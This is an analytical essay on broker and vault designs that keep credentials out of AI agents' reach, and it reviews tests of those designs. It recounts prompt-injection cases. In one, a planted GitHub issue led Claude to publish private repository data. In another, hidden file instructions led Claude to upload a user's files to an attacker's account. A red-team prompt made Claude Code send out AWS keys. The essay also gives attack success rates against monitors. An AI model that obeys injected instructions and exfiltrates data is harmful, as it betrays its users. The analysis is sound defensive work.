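Even a narrow token is better kept out of the sandbox, but the vault doesn't make a broad token safe, because the proxy also authenticates requests caused by prompt injection. hi120ki noted in an April 2026 review, *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, that the vault can't narrow a token's scope. To prevent posting with a Slack token that can both read channels and post messages, the administrator has to get a narrower token from Slack or block the posting tool.

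### An MCP call through the vault

A company using Managed Agents can create a vault for each of its users. According to Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, the company stores each MCP token with the address of the server that accepts it, then names the user's vault when it starts a session. Anthropic's API never returns the stored secrets. If the company also supplies a refresh token, Anthropic renews the access token when it expires.

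Suppose Claude wants to create an issue through GitHub's MCP server:

1. Claude requests the tool and supplies the title and text of the issue.
2. The call goes to a dedicated proxy, along with a token that identifies the session.
3. The proxy searches the session's vaults for a credential with the same server address. If several vaults have one, it uses the first match. If none does, it tries to connect without a credential.
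4. The proxy adds the GitHub token, calls the server and returns the result.

The GitHub token therefore stays out of the harness, the sandbox and the model's context. An attacker could steal it only by breaking into the vault or proxy, or if a server sent the token back in a reply.

Anyone with API access to a company's workspace can attach any vault in that workspace to a session. An employee could therefore start an agent with a colleague's vault and read the colleague's Notion pages, without any prompt injection. hi120ki released a separate interface that lets users register only their own credentials and uses their verified identity to choose the vault. A company that lets employees create sessions directly needs a similar control.

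Pluto Security (2026) inspected the service from inside a sandbox in April 2026 and called the vault the service's strongest security property. However, it based that finding on Anthropic's description and reported no attempt to extract a stored credential. Its experiments confirmed that code in the sandbox could read ordinary environment variables and mounted files, so the vault protects only the secrets stored in it.

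### Can code in the sandbox read the Git token?

Managed Agents can also copy a GitHub repository into the sandbox, where Claude edits it with Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes using the repository's access token to make the copy, then configuring the copy's Git "remote" (the saved address of the original repository) to use the same token. Claude can then fetch and upload changes without handling the token.

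That wording is worrying because developers often do this by writing the token into the remote's address. Git saves the address as plain text in the repository's configuration file, which any code in the sandbox can read. The sandbox provider E2B removes credentials from the address after cloning a repository unless the developer turns on "dangerously_store_credentials".

Anthropic's current setup page, *Accessing GitHub*, says that the token is used to clone the repository and push changes, and that the API won't return it. It doesn't say whether code in the sandbox can read the token. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (June 2026) is clearer. It says that GitHub repository tokens are kept in a separate vault and that a proxy decrypts them only when needed.

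*Managed Agents — Environments & Resources*, a reference file that appears to come from the instructions Anthropic supplies to Claude Code, gives the most explicit account. According to this file, Git commands go through a proxy on Anthropic's side, which adds the token after the request leaves the sandbox, so the token never enters the container.

So the answer is almost certainly no, and "wired into the remote" was a misleading description of a remote that leads through a proxy. This conclusion still relies on Anthropic's account of its own design, and none of the tests Pluto Security describes involved a mounted repository. A developer could check in a minute by printing the remote's address inside a sandbox.

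Code that can't read the token can still use it to upload changes through the proxy. For an agent that only reviews code, the developer can prevent this by using a read-only GitHub token.

### Sandboxes on the customer's own machines

In May 2026, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announced two features for companies that want to keep more of an agent's work inside their own networks. With a self-hosted sandbox, the customer runs a program called a worker, which collects tool calls from a queue at Anthropic, runs them locally and sends back the results. The model and harness stay with Anthropic, so any file that Claude reads still leaves the company. (Anthropic now also offers a way to self-host the whole service.)

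MCP tunnels let Claude call MCP servers inside a private network. The customer installs a small gateway that opens an outbound connection to Anthropic, so the servers don't need public addresses. A company can use tunnels and self-hosted sandboxes together or separately.

Self-hosting makes the customer responsible for some of the credential protection. According to Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes*, these sandboxes don't accept mounted GitHub repositories, so the customer has to find another way to authenticate Git. Some sandbox providers can help, such as Vercel, whose firewall adds credentials to requests as they leave the sandbox.

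The worker also needs its own secret, an environment key that lets it collect work and submit results. In Anthropic's quickstart, the user exports this key as an environment variable on the machine where the agent's tool calls run. That may be acceptable for a trial, but Anthropic's *Security model* tells customers to keep the key in a secrets manager and to restrict the sandbox's outbound traffic themselves.

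### One HTTPS request through Agent Vault

Infisical released Agent Vault as open-source software in April 2026 and announced a commercial successor, Agent Proxy, in July. The current commercial product is again called Agent Vault and is still in preview. The Agent Proxy documentation describes a request's route in the most detail, and the current version uses the same basic route.

Suppose a coding agent uses curl, a common command-line program for sending web requests, to create an issue at api.github.com. As Infisical describes the process:

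1. A launcher starts the agent with the environment variable HTTPS_PROXY set to the broker's address. Many programs read this variable and send their web traffic there. The launcher also makes programs trust certificates from the company's own certificate authority.
2. curl connects to the broker and asks for a tunnel to api.github.com. The request includes a token that identifies the agent, and the broker refuses the connection if the token is missing or invalid.
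3. An ordinary proxy would now pass the encrypted data along without being able to read it. The broker instead presents its own certificate for api.github.com. Because curl trusts the company's authority, it accepts the certificate and encrypts the request so that the broker can read it.
4. The broker decrypts the request and looks for the host in the list of services this agent may use. The current version can also limit a service to certain methods and paths, such as reading but not writing.
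5. The broker adds the GitHub token as a header, or puts it in place of a dummy value that the agent sent.
6. The broker opens a second encrypted connection, checks GitHub's real certificate in the usual way, and forwards the request. GitHub's reply returns by the same route.

Anyone who could sign with the certificate authority could impersonate any website to these agents. Infisical keeps the main private key on its server and gives each broker a certificate that lasts seven days, which the broker uses to make 24-hour certificates for individual hosts. An attacker who broke into a broker could therefore use the stolen certificate to impersonate websites for at most a week, though the credentials in the broker's memory would be more immediately useful.

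The dummy value, or placeholder, is needed because many programs refuse to start without a key. In *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token*, which covers managed agents on Google's Gemini API, Schmid (2026) gives GitHub's command-line tool the word "dummy" as its token, and a proxy replaces it with the real token in outgoing requests. Anthropic added the same method to its vaults in June 2026, according to another post titled *New in Claude Managed Agents*. Command-line programs in the sandbox get a placeholder, and the real key goes only to domains the customer has listed.

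The agent holds both the placeholder and a token for the broker. Infisical calls this a session token in the current version of Agent Vault, and its lifetime can be 30 minutes, several days or unlimited. The token can't be used to retrieve a stored secret, but a thief could misuse it in the same way as the identity token in Posta's gateway design, so the broker should accept connections only from the company's agent machines. If someone revokes the session, the broker stops accepting the token within about a minute by default.

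| | At the tool call | On the network connection |
|---|---|---|
| Example | MCP tools in Managed Agents | Agent Vault |
| What the agent sends | A tool name and arguments | A web request, with a placeholder or no credential |
| How the proxy chooses a credential | By the MCP server's address | By the host, and optionally the method and path |
| What it works with | Services that have an MCP server | Programs that send their key unchanged in a web request |
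| Decrypts traffic from programs in the sandbox | No | Yes |

*Never Give an AI Agent a Credential* (Bhinder, 2026) describes using the open-source version of Agent Vault at TRM Labs, a blockchain analysis company. TRM Labs kept its secrets in HashiCorp Vault, which Agent Vault couldn't read, so Bhinder built the connection with Claude's help. A repeated test confirmed that the real credential reached the outside service and that a changed secret reached the broker. Reviews by other AI agents found a database error that would have stopped the broker from starting. This is useful evidence that the broker works in a realistic setup, but Bhinder doesn't describe any attempt to steal a secret through it.

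### When the real key comes back

Infisical's *How Agent Vault Works* demonstrates the broker with a website that repeats back whatever it receives. Claude Code sends the same placeholder with and without the broker, but the site returns the real credential when the broker is used and the placeholder when it isn't.

The real credential in the reply proves, as Infisical says, that the broker replaced the placeholder on the way out. But the reply also goes back to the agent, so Claude can read the credential. This contradicts Infisical's statement that the placeholder was the only thing "that ever lived in Claude". Most services don't repeat a caller's key, but a debugging page or a poorly written error message might. An administrator should check for this before adding a service, or have the broker remove the key from replies.

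Anthropic is more open about this limit in its documentation for placeholders. Its proxy replaces values only in outgoing requests, so if a program in the sandbox uses a stored secret to get a temporary token, that token arrives in the sandbox unaltered. Anthropic advises customers to obtain the temporary token themselves and put it in the vault.

Replacing placeholders in the body of a request is also risky. Suppose a prompt injection tells an agent to write its Notion placeholder into a Notion page. If the proxy replaces placeholders in request bodies, the real key will end up on the page, where the agent and other readers can see it. Anthropic lets customers restrict replacement to headers, and its sample Notion credential does this. But if a customer omits the setting, the proxy replaces placeholders in both headers and bodies. Headers alone would be a better default, since most services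 read their keys from there.

### Programs that don't work with a placeholder

Adding a credential on the connection works when a program sends its key unchanged. With Amazon's cloud services, the program instead uses the secret to calculate a signature for each request and never sends the secret itself. A program that has only a placeholder calculates the wrong signature, and the placeholder isn't in the request for the proxy to replace. The proxy would have to sign the request again with the real secret, using Amazon's method.

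The whole operation can instead run outside the sandbox. *Managed Agents — Tools & Skills*, from the same reference material, suggests an MCP server or a custom tool for such cases. With a custom tool, Claude requests an action, and the customer's application performs it with a credential that the sandbox never receives. This works with any kind of authentication, but the application must check its inputs carefully because a prompt injection can affect them.

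Some programs check a key's format when they start and may reject a placeholder. Others don't read the settings that tell them to trust the broker's certificates. A program with a pinned certificate is harder to accommodate because it accepts only a particular certificate or key, so it rejects the broker's even if the rest of the machine trusts it. The company would have to change the program, use another one, or let its traffic through without adding a credential.

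The vendor has to build separate support for each protocol other than HTTP. Agent Proxy couldn't handle SSH, which engineers use to log in to servers and sometimes to transfer code, so Infisical recommended using Git over HTTPS instead. By November 2026, Infisical's *Agent Vault* page listed databases and SSH servers among the things an agent could reach without holding a credential. Infisical also has a separate product that removes much of the limitation by giving the agent a local port for each database or server and having a gateway log in at the other end.

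### Closing the other ways out

A program can bypass the proxy by ignoring the HTTPS_PROXY variable, and code written by the model can delete the variable. If the agent then contacts GitHub directly, it sends only a useless placeholder, so the key is still safe.

However, a direct connection bypasses the broker's other protections. The broker doesn't log it or apply its limits on hosts, methods and paths. An agent that has already fetched private data through the broker could send that data directly to an attacker's server. It could also use any real key it found elsewhere on the machine.

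A company therefore needs a firewall that lets the agent's machine connect only to the broker. It also needs to set the broker to reject requests to unlisted hosts. By default, Agent Proxy forwards those requests without adding a credential, so that agents can read documentation and install packages. Rejecting them is safer, but someone has to maintain the list, and a listed service such as GitHub can still receive stolen data.

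Running the broker on the same machine as the agent weakens the separation further, because code that escapes the agent's restrictions might read the broker's memory or files. Infisical admits that its local demonstration provides no isolation and recommends a separate machine for production. The launcher refuses to start if the agent has permission to read a secret that the broker is supposed to hide, unless the user overrides this check. The check is sensible because an administrator could easily grant that permission by mistake.

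Managed Agents had the necessary network restrictions when Pluto Security tested it. With the proxy settings removed, programs in the sandbox couldn't look up internet addresses, and direct connections to known addresses timed out. When Pluto Security copied the sandbox's proxy token to another container, the proxy rejected it.

But the list of permitted hosts was longer than the customer's settings showed. Pluto Security had allowed only api.github.com, but the proxy token listed six more hosts, including an error-reporting service and one of Anthropic's test systems. Any code in the sandbox could read the list and learn where it could send data. The default settings also allowed nearly all outbound traffic.

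### Nine agents at a healthcare company

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a 90-day effort to secure nine agents in production at a healthcare technology company. The agents used OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, and each had its own virtual machine on Google Cloud. Maiti is a security executive who helped protect the system.

On 11 March 2026, an audit found four high-severity problems:

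- One agent's shell startup file, .bashrc, contained 12 credentials, including a GitHub personal access token and keys for the Amazon service that ran the model.
- Two agents had configuration files that every user and process on the machine could read. Such files held all of an agent's stored credentials.
- Another agent's startup file contained a key for the same Amazon service.

The audit also found tokens in less prominent files, and those findings were still open when Maiti wrote the paper. Six of the nine machines had no problem above low severity.

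The AI agent that the staff had set up to do the audit fixed the four serious problems the same day. It deleted the keys from the startup files and made the configuration files readable only by their owner. These changes helped but left much of the risk in place. An agent running as the files' owner could still read its own credentials. The auditing agent also saved backups of the startup files, which presumably still contained the keys, and Maiti doesn't mention replacing any exposed key.

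Maiti's longer-term solution is a "sidecar", a second container that runs beside each agent's container and holds the agent's credentials. To call Claude, for example, the agent sends its request to a local address, and the sidecar adds the key and forwards the request to Anthropic. Because the agent contacts the sidecar directly, the sidecar doesn't have to imitate Anthropic's certificate, which Agent Vault would have to do. But this works only if the address that the agent's software calls can be changed.

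The plan also includes a network policy that limits each agent to a short list of outside hosts. Kubernetes, the system that would run the containers, applies such a policy to the agent and its sidecar together. The agent could therefore skip the sidecar and contact a permitted host directly. It wouldn't have a key, but it would avoid the sidecar's limits on the rate and size of requests.

The abstract describes this architecture as deployed, but the paper later lists the sidecar and network policy as part of the "current migration target", and the newest virtual machines still kept credentials in files. Maiti writes that the sidecar "eliminates the entire class" of credential exposures found in the audit, but reports no audit after a move to sidecars. The improvement between the two states of the system came from deleting keys and tightening file permissions.

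The healthcare case is therefore better evidence that exposed keys are a problem than that a sidecar solves it. The company handled medical data and had been hardening its machines for weeks, but it still had a dozen keys in one startup file. A sidecar would plausibly have kept agents from reading those keys, but only if someone had also removed the old copies.

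## Corvic and CapSeal: two tests of whether the secret stays hidden

Maiti proposed a sidecar without testing whether it hid the keys. Two other papers from 2026 did test credential brokers. In April, *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) compared a research prototype with systems that give the agent the secret directly. In September, Kenney and colleagues looked for leaks in Corvic Security Vault, their employer's product.

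Corvic and CapSeal both had to show that the secret was absent, which is difficult because a poor search also finds nothing. Their results are only as convincing as the evidence that the same test would have caught a leak.

### Searching the sandbox for a key

In Corvic's design, the agent's code names a connector and the vault adds the credential to the request. Kenney and colleagues ran two experiments in the company's own account on 27 September 2026, one with a connector for GitHub and the other with a connector for FRED, the economic database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. In each, Python code in the sandbox ran a fixed list of probes. The researchers had decided beforehand what would count as a pass.

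Some probes checked the places where code written to steal secrets would probably look first. The sandbox had 20 environment variables, and none had a suspicious name or a value in a common token format. The code also tried 12 usual locations for credential files, and none existed. Finally, it built a request to GitHub and inspected it before sending. The request had no "Authorization" header, so the vault must add that header somewhere the code can't see.

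Other probes tried the internal addresses where Amazon's and Google's clouds provide credentials to the programs they host. If those addresses had responded, hostile code might have obtained a cloud credential without the GitHub token. Both requests timed out after six seconds, so the addresses were unreachable during the test, but this doesn't prove that the sandbox always blocks them.

All 16 probes gave the expected result. They covered seven areas, with one to five probes in each. Kenney and colleagues accept that the sample is too small to estimate how often the vault would fail.

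### One call that should work and several that shouldn't

The most informative probes tested destination binding, the rule that a broker adds a credential only to requests for the service it belongs to. This needs two kinds of check.

The positive control was a request to GitHub for the details of the logged-in user. The code supplied no credential, but GitHub returned an account's identity, so the vault must have logged in on the code's behalf.

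For the negative controls, the code contacted sites that should not receive a credential. Three were echo services, which send back whatever they receive. All three replied, and no reply contained an "Authorization" header or anything resembling a token. The code also requested the list of models from OpenAI's API while the GitHub connector was attached. OpenAI refused because the request had no credential.

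Together, the positive and negative controls show that the vault added the GitHub token to requests for GitHub and left it out for the other sites tested. Without the negative controls, a vault that added the token to every outgoing request would also have passed, and any website the agent visited could then have collected it. The positive control ruled out a vault that never added a token.

Corvic's echo services were outside the connector's permitted destination, so the probes don't show what would happen if GitHub or another approved service repeated the key in a reply. The site in Infisical's demonstration was permitted, and it returned the real key.

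The search for leaked keys could also have missed an unusual key or an encoded copy, because it relied on familiar token formats and suspicious names. A better method would be to store a unique fake secret in a connector for a test server, then search everything the agent can read for that exact value and its common encodings.

### The connector that failed without leaking

The FRED connector didn't work. FRED rejected the request with a message that the "api_key" variable was missing. Corvic's vault had been set up to put the key in an "Authorization" header, while FRED expects it as a parameter in the web address.

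Kenney and colleagues found no disclosure of the key and no unauthorized access, so they recorded a functional failure with a secure outcome. They scored security and functionality separately, so all 16 probes could pass even though one of the two connectors was broken. They conclude that storing credentials centrally doesn't ensure that the broker sends each one in the form its service requires, and they recommend testing every connector against its provider's rules.

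Moving the FRED key into the web address would fix the call, but the key would then need protection in logs too, because servers and proxies often record addresses. The paper's deployment advice includes removing such keys from logs.

The failure also weakens the FRED experiment as a security test. Other sites received no credential, but the experiment never showed that the vault could add the FRED key to a request at all. The evidence for destination binding therefore comes mainly from the GitHub experiment, which included one successful login, two echo services and one unrelated API.

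### What the probes missed

Kenney and colleagues list several attacks they didn't test. One uses a redirect, in which an approved service sends the client to another address. A vault that followed the redirect and kept the "Authorization" header would give the token to the second site. Another is DNS rebinding, in which the owner of a domain changes the address it points to after the vault has checked it. The request could then go to a machine on a private network.

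They also didn't test whether an attacker could capture new tokens when the vault refreshed an OAuth login, or whether credentials could leak through MCP sessions or browser tools. They couldn't verify how the vault encrypts stored tokens, separates customers or keeps its logs.

The vendor's own staff used expert judgment to assign the paper's before-and-after threat scores, which are out of 25. The scores cover much more than the experiments did, and the last column below compares them with the probes.

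| Threat | Before the vault | After the vault | What the probes add |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 | The GitHub call worked without one |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 | Nothing |
| Credential sent to another site | 20 | 4 | Support from the echo services and OpenAI |
| Credential found in the sandbox | 20 | 4 | Support from the searches |
| Over-privileged connector | 20 | 15 | Nothing |
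| Reuse of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 | Nothing |
| Leak through logs or errors | 16 | 8 | Nothing about the vault's own logs |
| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 | The FRED connector failed safely |

No probe gave a model a hostile instruction, so the halving of the risk from indirect prompt injection is untested and is the hardest change to assess. The small change for an over-privileged connector is easier to believe, since a vault doesn't narrow a token's permissions.

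### A handle instead of a key

CapSeal is designed to hide a credential from the agent and limit what the agent can do with it. The agent receives a handle, a reference to a stored secret that the broker will use only for certain actions. Jin and colleagues built the broker as a program that runs on the agent's machine.

Their example is a request to a chat service, which goes through these steps:

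1. The agent's software connects to the broker through a local socket, a channel between programs on one machine. The broker asks the operating system which process is at the other end, so the process can't simply claim to be another one.
2. The agent asks to use the stored key called OPENAI_API_KEY. It specifies the method (POST), the host (api.example.com), the path (/v1/chat/completions) and a template for the body of the request.
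3. The broker compares this with its policy. It can grant the request, refuse it or require further approval. If it grants the request, the agent gets a handle.
4. To make the call, the agent sends the handle and the body, along with a sequence number, a random value and the time. The broker checks that the session is active and the handle hasn't expired, been cancelled or run out of permitted calls. It also rejects a repeated message.
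5. The broker checks the method, host and path, then the size of the body and the headers. It refuses any login header that the agent has supplied.
6. The broker checks the body against the template, adds the real key and sends the request. It removes credentials from the reply before returning it.

The paper is inconsistent about the last step. In one passage the broker adds the key before it checks the body, but in another a bad body stops the request before the broker uses the key. The second order is safer because the broker never handles the key for a request it will reject.

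A handle is safer than a bearer token because it works only in the session and on the channel for which the broker issued it. Someone who finds one in a log can't use it from another machine. Malicious code inside the agent's own process can still use it, though only within the limits the broker enforces. All of this assumes that the attacker doesn't control the operating system. With administrator access, they could read the broker's memory or replace the program. Jin and colleagues leave that case out of scope.

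### Why the destination alone isn't enough

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an attack where the ban on login headers from the agent would have mattered. A malicious file in a user's work folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's Anthropic API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's Anthropic account. The outbound filter allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's own address, which the product must reach to work.

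Destination binding would not have prevented this, because the attacker supplied their own key. Anthropic added a proxy that accepts only requests with the session's own token. CapSeal's rule has a similar effect, provided that a firewall or sandbox stops the agent from bypassing the broker and contacting the service directly.

CapSeal's template restricts requests further. The policy could allow a chat request but refuse a file upload to the same host, or reject a body with unexpected fields. But a chat request has to contain free text, so if a prompt injection makes the agent put customer records in the message, the body may still match the template. The restriction is more useful for actions with a few fixed options, such as setting an issue's status to "open" or "closed".

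### Why the broker runs SSH commands

To log in to a remote machine over SSH, an engineer usually signs a challenge from the machine with a private key. A broker could keep the key and just provide signatures, which is how the common practice of SSH agent forwarding works. (The "agent" in that name is a small program that holds keys and has nothing to do with AI.)

Jin and colleagues reject this approach because access to a signing service is almost as useful as the key. The AI agent could request a signature to log in to a different machine, or run any command once connected. The broker would have to determine how each signature was going to be used, which is difficult to enforce.

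In CapSeal, the broker logs in and runs the command itself, then returns the output. The handle restricts the machine, the username and the start of the command, and it caps the number of arguments and the amount of output. In the paper's example, the caps are three arguments and 2,048 bytes. Engineers who rely on agent forwarding would have to change how they work, which Jin and colleagues accept in exchange for a clearer boundary.

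The broker must also compare the remote machine's public key with a stored copy, so that an impostor with the right name can't receive the command. The example gives the stored value as "ssh-ed25519", the name of a common key type, perhaps because the real value was shortened for publication. If the broker compared only the type, it would accept many other machines.

### One clear difference and three ties

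Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two baselines, which they describe only as "direct-secret" systems. They used local HTTP and SSH targets and tested three situations on each: a legitimate task, an attempt to reveal the key, and an attempt to use it outside the permitted scope.

| Result | Each baseline | CapSeal |
|---|---:|---:|
| HTTP key leakage rate | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| SSH key leakage rate | 0.000 | 0.000 |
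| Unauthorized HTTP use | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Unauthorized SSH use | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Legitimate tasks completed, HTTP and SSH | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Only the HTTP leakage test shows a security advantage for CapSeal. The baselines leaked the key every time, and CapSeal never did. In the SSH leakage test, no system leaked its secret, and the attempts at unauthorized use failed against every system. CapSeal may well be better at preventing these attacks, but these tests can't show it because the unprotected systems also passed.

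The HTTP result is also less informative than a drop from 100% to zero suggests. The scenarios used fixed prompts and scripted drivers, and the paper names no language model in these tests. A script that asks for a readable key and prints it will succeed every time. The confidence interval for unauthorized use, 0 to 3.7%, corresponds to about 100 trials, but repeating a script 100 times provides little evidence of how a model would respond to 100 different attacks.

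Anthropic tested a live model in an internal exercise in February 2026. A researcher sent an employee a prompt that looked like routine work but told Claude Code to read the user's Amazon credentials, encode them and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The scripted baselines in CapSeal were therefore not unreasonably pessimistic, at least when the agent can reach the key and the instruction appears to come from the user.

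The delay CapSeal adds is unlikely to be a reason to reject it. Jin and colleagues made 500 timed requests for each system and protocol. CapSeal added a median of 0.149 milliseconds to an HTTP request and 0.208 milliseconds to an SSH command. The HTTP request took 0.160 milliseconds without CapSeal. The targets were local, and the SSH figure excludes the initial login. A model often takes several seconds to choose its next step, so users wouldn't notice the delay unless the policy also required a remote check or human approval.

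CapSeal was faster than two other security designs in the same comparison. Jin and colleagues rebuilt those two designs from public descriptions, so the ranking may not hold for the original software.

### Running real attacks against a brokered agent

Kenney and colleagues say the most valuable next step would be to run an established prompt-injection benchmark on an agent that uses a vault. AgentDojo is an obvious choice. Its agents carry out tasks in areas such as banking and travel while reading data that contains hostile instructions, and the benchmark records both successful attacks and completed tasks.

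No published study appears to have done this in a way that tests whether a broker keeps its credentials secret. The closest is Kodathala's (2026) test of *aiAuthZ*, a gateway that checks each tool call and includes a credential broker. Kodathala ran two models on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with 20 combinations of task and attack for each. The gateway blocked seven calls that would have served the attacker, because its policy allowed payments only to known recipients. But no attack had succeeded against either model without the gateway, so the gateway could not lower the attack success rate. The policy also blocked a legitimate payment to a new recipient, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%.

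Kodathala attributes the blocked calls to the list of recipients, and any gateway with the same list would have stopped them. The experiment didn't test whether the broker's secrets could leak. Kodathala also ran separate tests with two agent programs. When the programs kept their built-in shell, file and web tools, the model used those for the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway. A future study should include this problem.

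A much larger experiment by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, tested permissions similar to CapSeal's handles. Their system issues a short-lived permission for one agent, session and action. It can also reject an important value, such as a payment recipient, if that value comes only from untrusted text. They ran all 949 of AgentDojo's attacked tasks with two models:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without the system | Attacks that succeeded with it |
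|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0.00% |

The unprotected agents failed often in this test, so the improvement is meaningful. With GPT-5.4, the share of user tasks completed hardly changed under attack, from 75.68% to 75.04%, but fell by 7.2 percentage points when there was no attack. The results are good evidence that rules on individual actions can stop many injected instructions, but they aren't evidence about credential brokers, because the experiment didn't test where the agent's secrets were stored. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also wrote the rules after reading descriptions of the benchmark's tasks. A company can't know its employees' future requests in such detail, so its rules would probably block more legitimate work or miss more attacks.

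Phishing would make another useful test. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models access to fictional account details and asked them to log in to websites, some of which were fake. The models sent account data to the wrong destination in 19.9% to 76.7% of the phishing runs. One condition, called a "vault policy", was only an instruction to the model, so the study didn't test a broker.

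A broker that compares web addresses exactly should reject the misspelled domains that fooled some of these models. It might still accept the correct domain without encryption, which was the most effective trick. When the user asked Claude Opus 4.8 to log in, it leaked data in 9.4% of the cases with a misspelled domain and 90.6% of those with an unencrypted connection. A broker that checked only the host name could also send a real token where anyone on the network route could read it, and the Corvic study lists no probe for this.

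A fixed set of attacks would still be an incomplete test, because real attackers change their wording when an attempt fails. *AutoDojo* (2026) automates this by rewriting injections based on whether the last one worked, and it raised attack success against many defences that had looked strong in fixed tests. According to *guardscope* (2026), only one published study has tried adaptive attacks on a monitor that enforces written rules. The monitor withstood them, but the study used a single attack template.

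A convincing experiment would therefore run the same adaptive attacks against three versions of an agent: one that can read its keys, one that uses a broker, and one that uses a broker with limits on each action. It would count leaked secrets separately from unauthorized actions. The broker alone should greatly reduce leaks, and any drop in unauthorized actions from the second version to the third would show how much the limits contribute.

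## The GitHub MCP server case: private data leaked without a stolen token

Hiding a secret from the model does little against an attack that uses the agent's own permissions. In the best-known example, a demonstration from May 2025, a stranger's text in a public repository led an agent to publish its user's private data. The agent used GitHub's official MCP server as intended, and nobody stole the token.

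### A request to look at the open issues

For *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), researchers at the security company Invariant Labs connected a GitHub account to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application, through GitHub's MCP server. The account had a public repository for a simple Pacman game and several private ones containing personal projects and information about the user. The model was Claude 4 Opus, which was then new.

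Anyone on GitHub can open an issue in a public repository. Playing the attacker, the researchers posted an issue containing instructions for any agent that read it in the Pacman repository. Then, playing the user, they asked Claude to look at the project's open issues.

Claude read the planted issue and followed its instructions. It fetched material from the private repositories and put it in a pull request (a proposed change to a project's files) in the Pacman repository, where anyone could read it. The pull request revealed the name of a private project and the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

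Invariant Labs reports a single successful run, which shows that the attack was possible but not how often it would have worked.

### Why a broker would have let it through

The attack needed tool calls to read issues, read private files and open a pull request, and the user's token permitted all three. As heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains, the server could reach the private repositories because it worked through the user's account.

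A broker could have kept the token in a vault and added it to each request, and the salary would still have become public. Neither destination binding nor a sender-constrained token would have helped, because the genuine client made all the requests and sent them to GitHub.

Invariant Labs calls this an architectural problem rather than a flaw in the server's code. Its conclusion that GitHub can't solve it alone by changing the server holds for the general problem but not for this attack, which a server setting GitHub added later can block.

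In *Exfil through an approved tool*, a page from a small security-tool project, akhilesharora found no official reply from GitHub to the report and no CVE, the usual public identifier for a software flaw. In August 2025, someone outside GitHub filed instructions for reproducing the attack, which also got no reply.

The same month, GitHub added secret scanning to the MCP server and presented it as a defence against prompt injection. The scanner looks for credentials in tool calls that involve public repositories. This helps protect keys, but the scanner would probably have let the pull request through because a salary doesn't look like a credential.

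### Chance, reach and duration

The expected payoff of a prompt injection is roughly the product of three quantities:

payoff = p × R × T

Here p is the chance that the injection succeeds, R is what the agent may reach, and T is how long the access lasts. A broker can reduce R by using a narrower credential, and can reduce T by ending access when the session ends. It doesn't change p, which depends on the model, the attacker's text and any filters between them.

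Suppose a developer has 20 private repositories, an injection has a 1% chance of success, and a session with the agent lasts one hour. If the agent can read a key that the developer replaces every 90 days, a thief can use it for an average of 45 days, or 1,080 hours.

| What the attacker gains | Chance (p) | Private repositories (R) | Hours (T) | Expected repository-hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
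| A copy of the broad key | 1% | 20 | 1,080 | 216 |
| A hijacked session, with the broad key in a broker | 1% | 20 | 1 | 0.2 |
| A hijacked session limited to one private repository | 1% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

By this measure, the stolen key is worth 21,600 times as much as the restricted session. Unlike a thief with the key, someone who hijacks a session can use only the agent's tools and has to get the model to carry out each step.

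But the formula overstates the importance of time when the attacker only wants to copy files, because an hour is long enough to copy all 20 repositories. Without time, the expected number of exposed repositories is p times R, which is 0.2 whether the key is stolen or kept in a broker. It falls to 0.01 only when the session is limited to one repository. The Invariant Labs demonstration matches the middle row, where the attacker gets the data even though the broker protects the key.

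How long the attacker has access matters more if they want to change code or read files that don't exist yet. It also affects the clean-up, since a company that discovers a hijacked session doesn't have to find and replace a key that may already be on someone else's computer.

### How often injections succeed

Models have become much harder to fool since the demonstration, but the measured success rate of attacks depends heavily on how hard the attacker tries. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, gives results from two kinds of test by the security company Gray Swan.

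The first uses 1,804 fixed attacks in 37 scenarios, which Gray Swan took from public competitions. The attacks are meant to make agents leak private data, destroy files or send money, for example. Against Fable 5.1, 0.1% of single attempts succeeded, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. Among other developers' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate at 15 attempts, 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. The comparison isn't exact, because Gray Swan tested the other models through their public services, which may have had different safeguards.

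The second test uses an automated attacker that improves its attacks by trial and error. Gray Swan trained it on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each of them. Anthropic reports results for an older version and a stronger new one. The table shows results for the new version, with and without Anthropic's "probes", which inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them.

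| Model, with extended thinking | Fixed attacks: success within 15 attempts | Adaptive attacks: share that succeeded | Adaptive attacks, with probes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | 86.87% | 34.09% |

Even with the probes on, the attacker found at least one successful attack against Fable 5.1 in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers this test much harsher than real conditions, because a real attacker doesn't know the target's exact setup and risks detection with each failed attempt. These are fair reasons not to use 12.80% as a forecast, but they apply less to a public project, whose attacker may be able to install the same agent and practise on it privately.

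Anthropic's safety classifiers pass some requests sent to Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack without probes came through that older model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The success rate for Fable 5.1 therefore depends on the weakest model that might answer, which the user may not have chosen.

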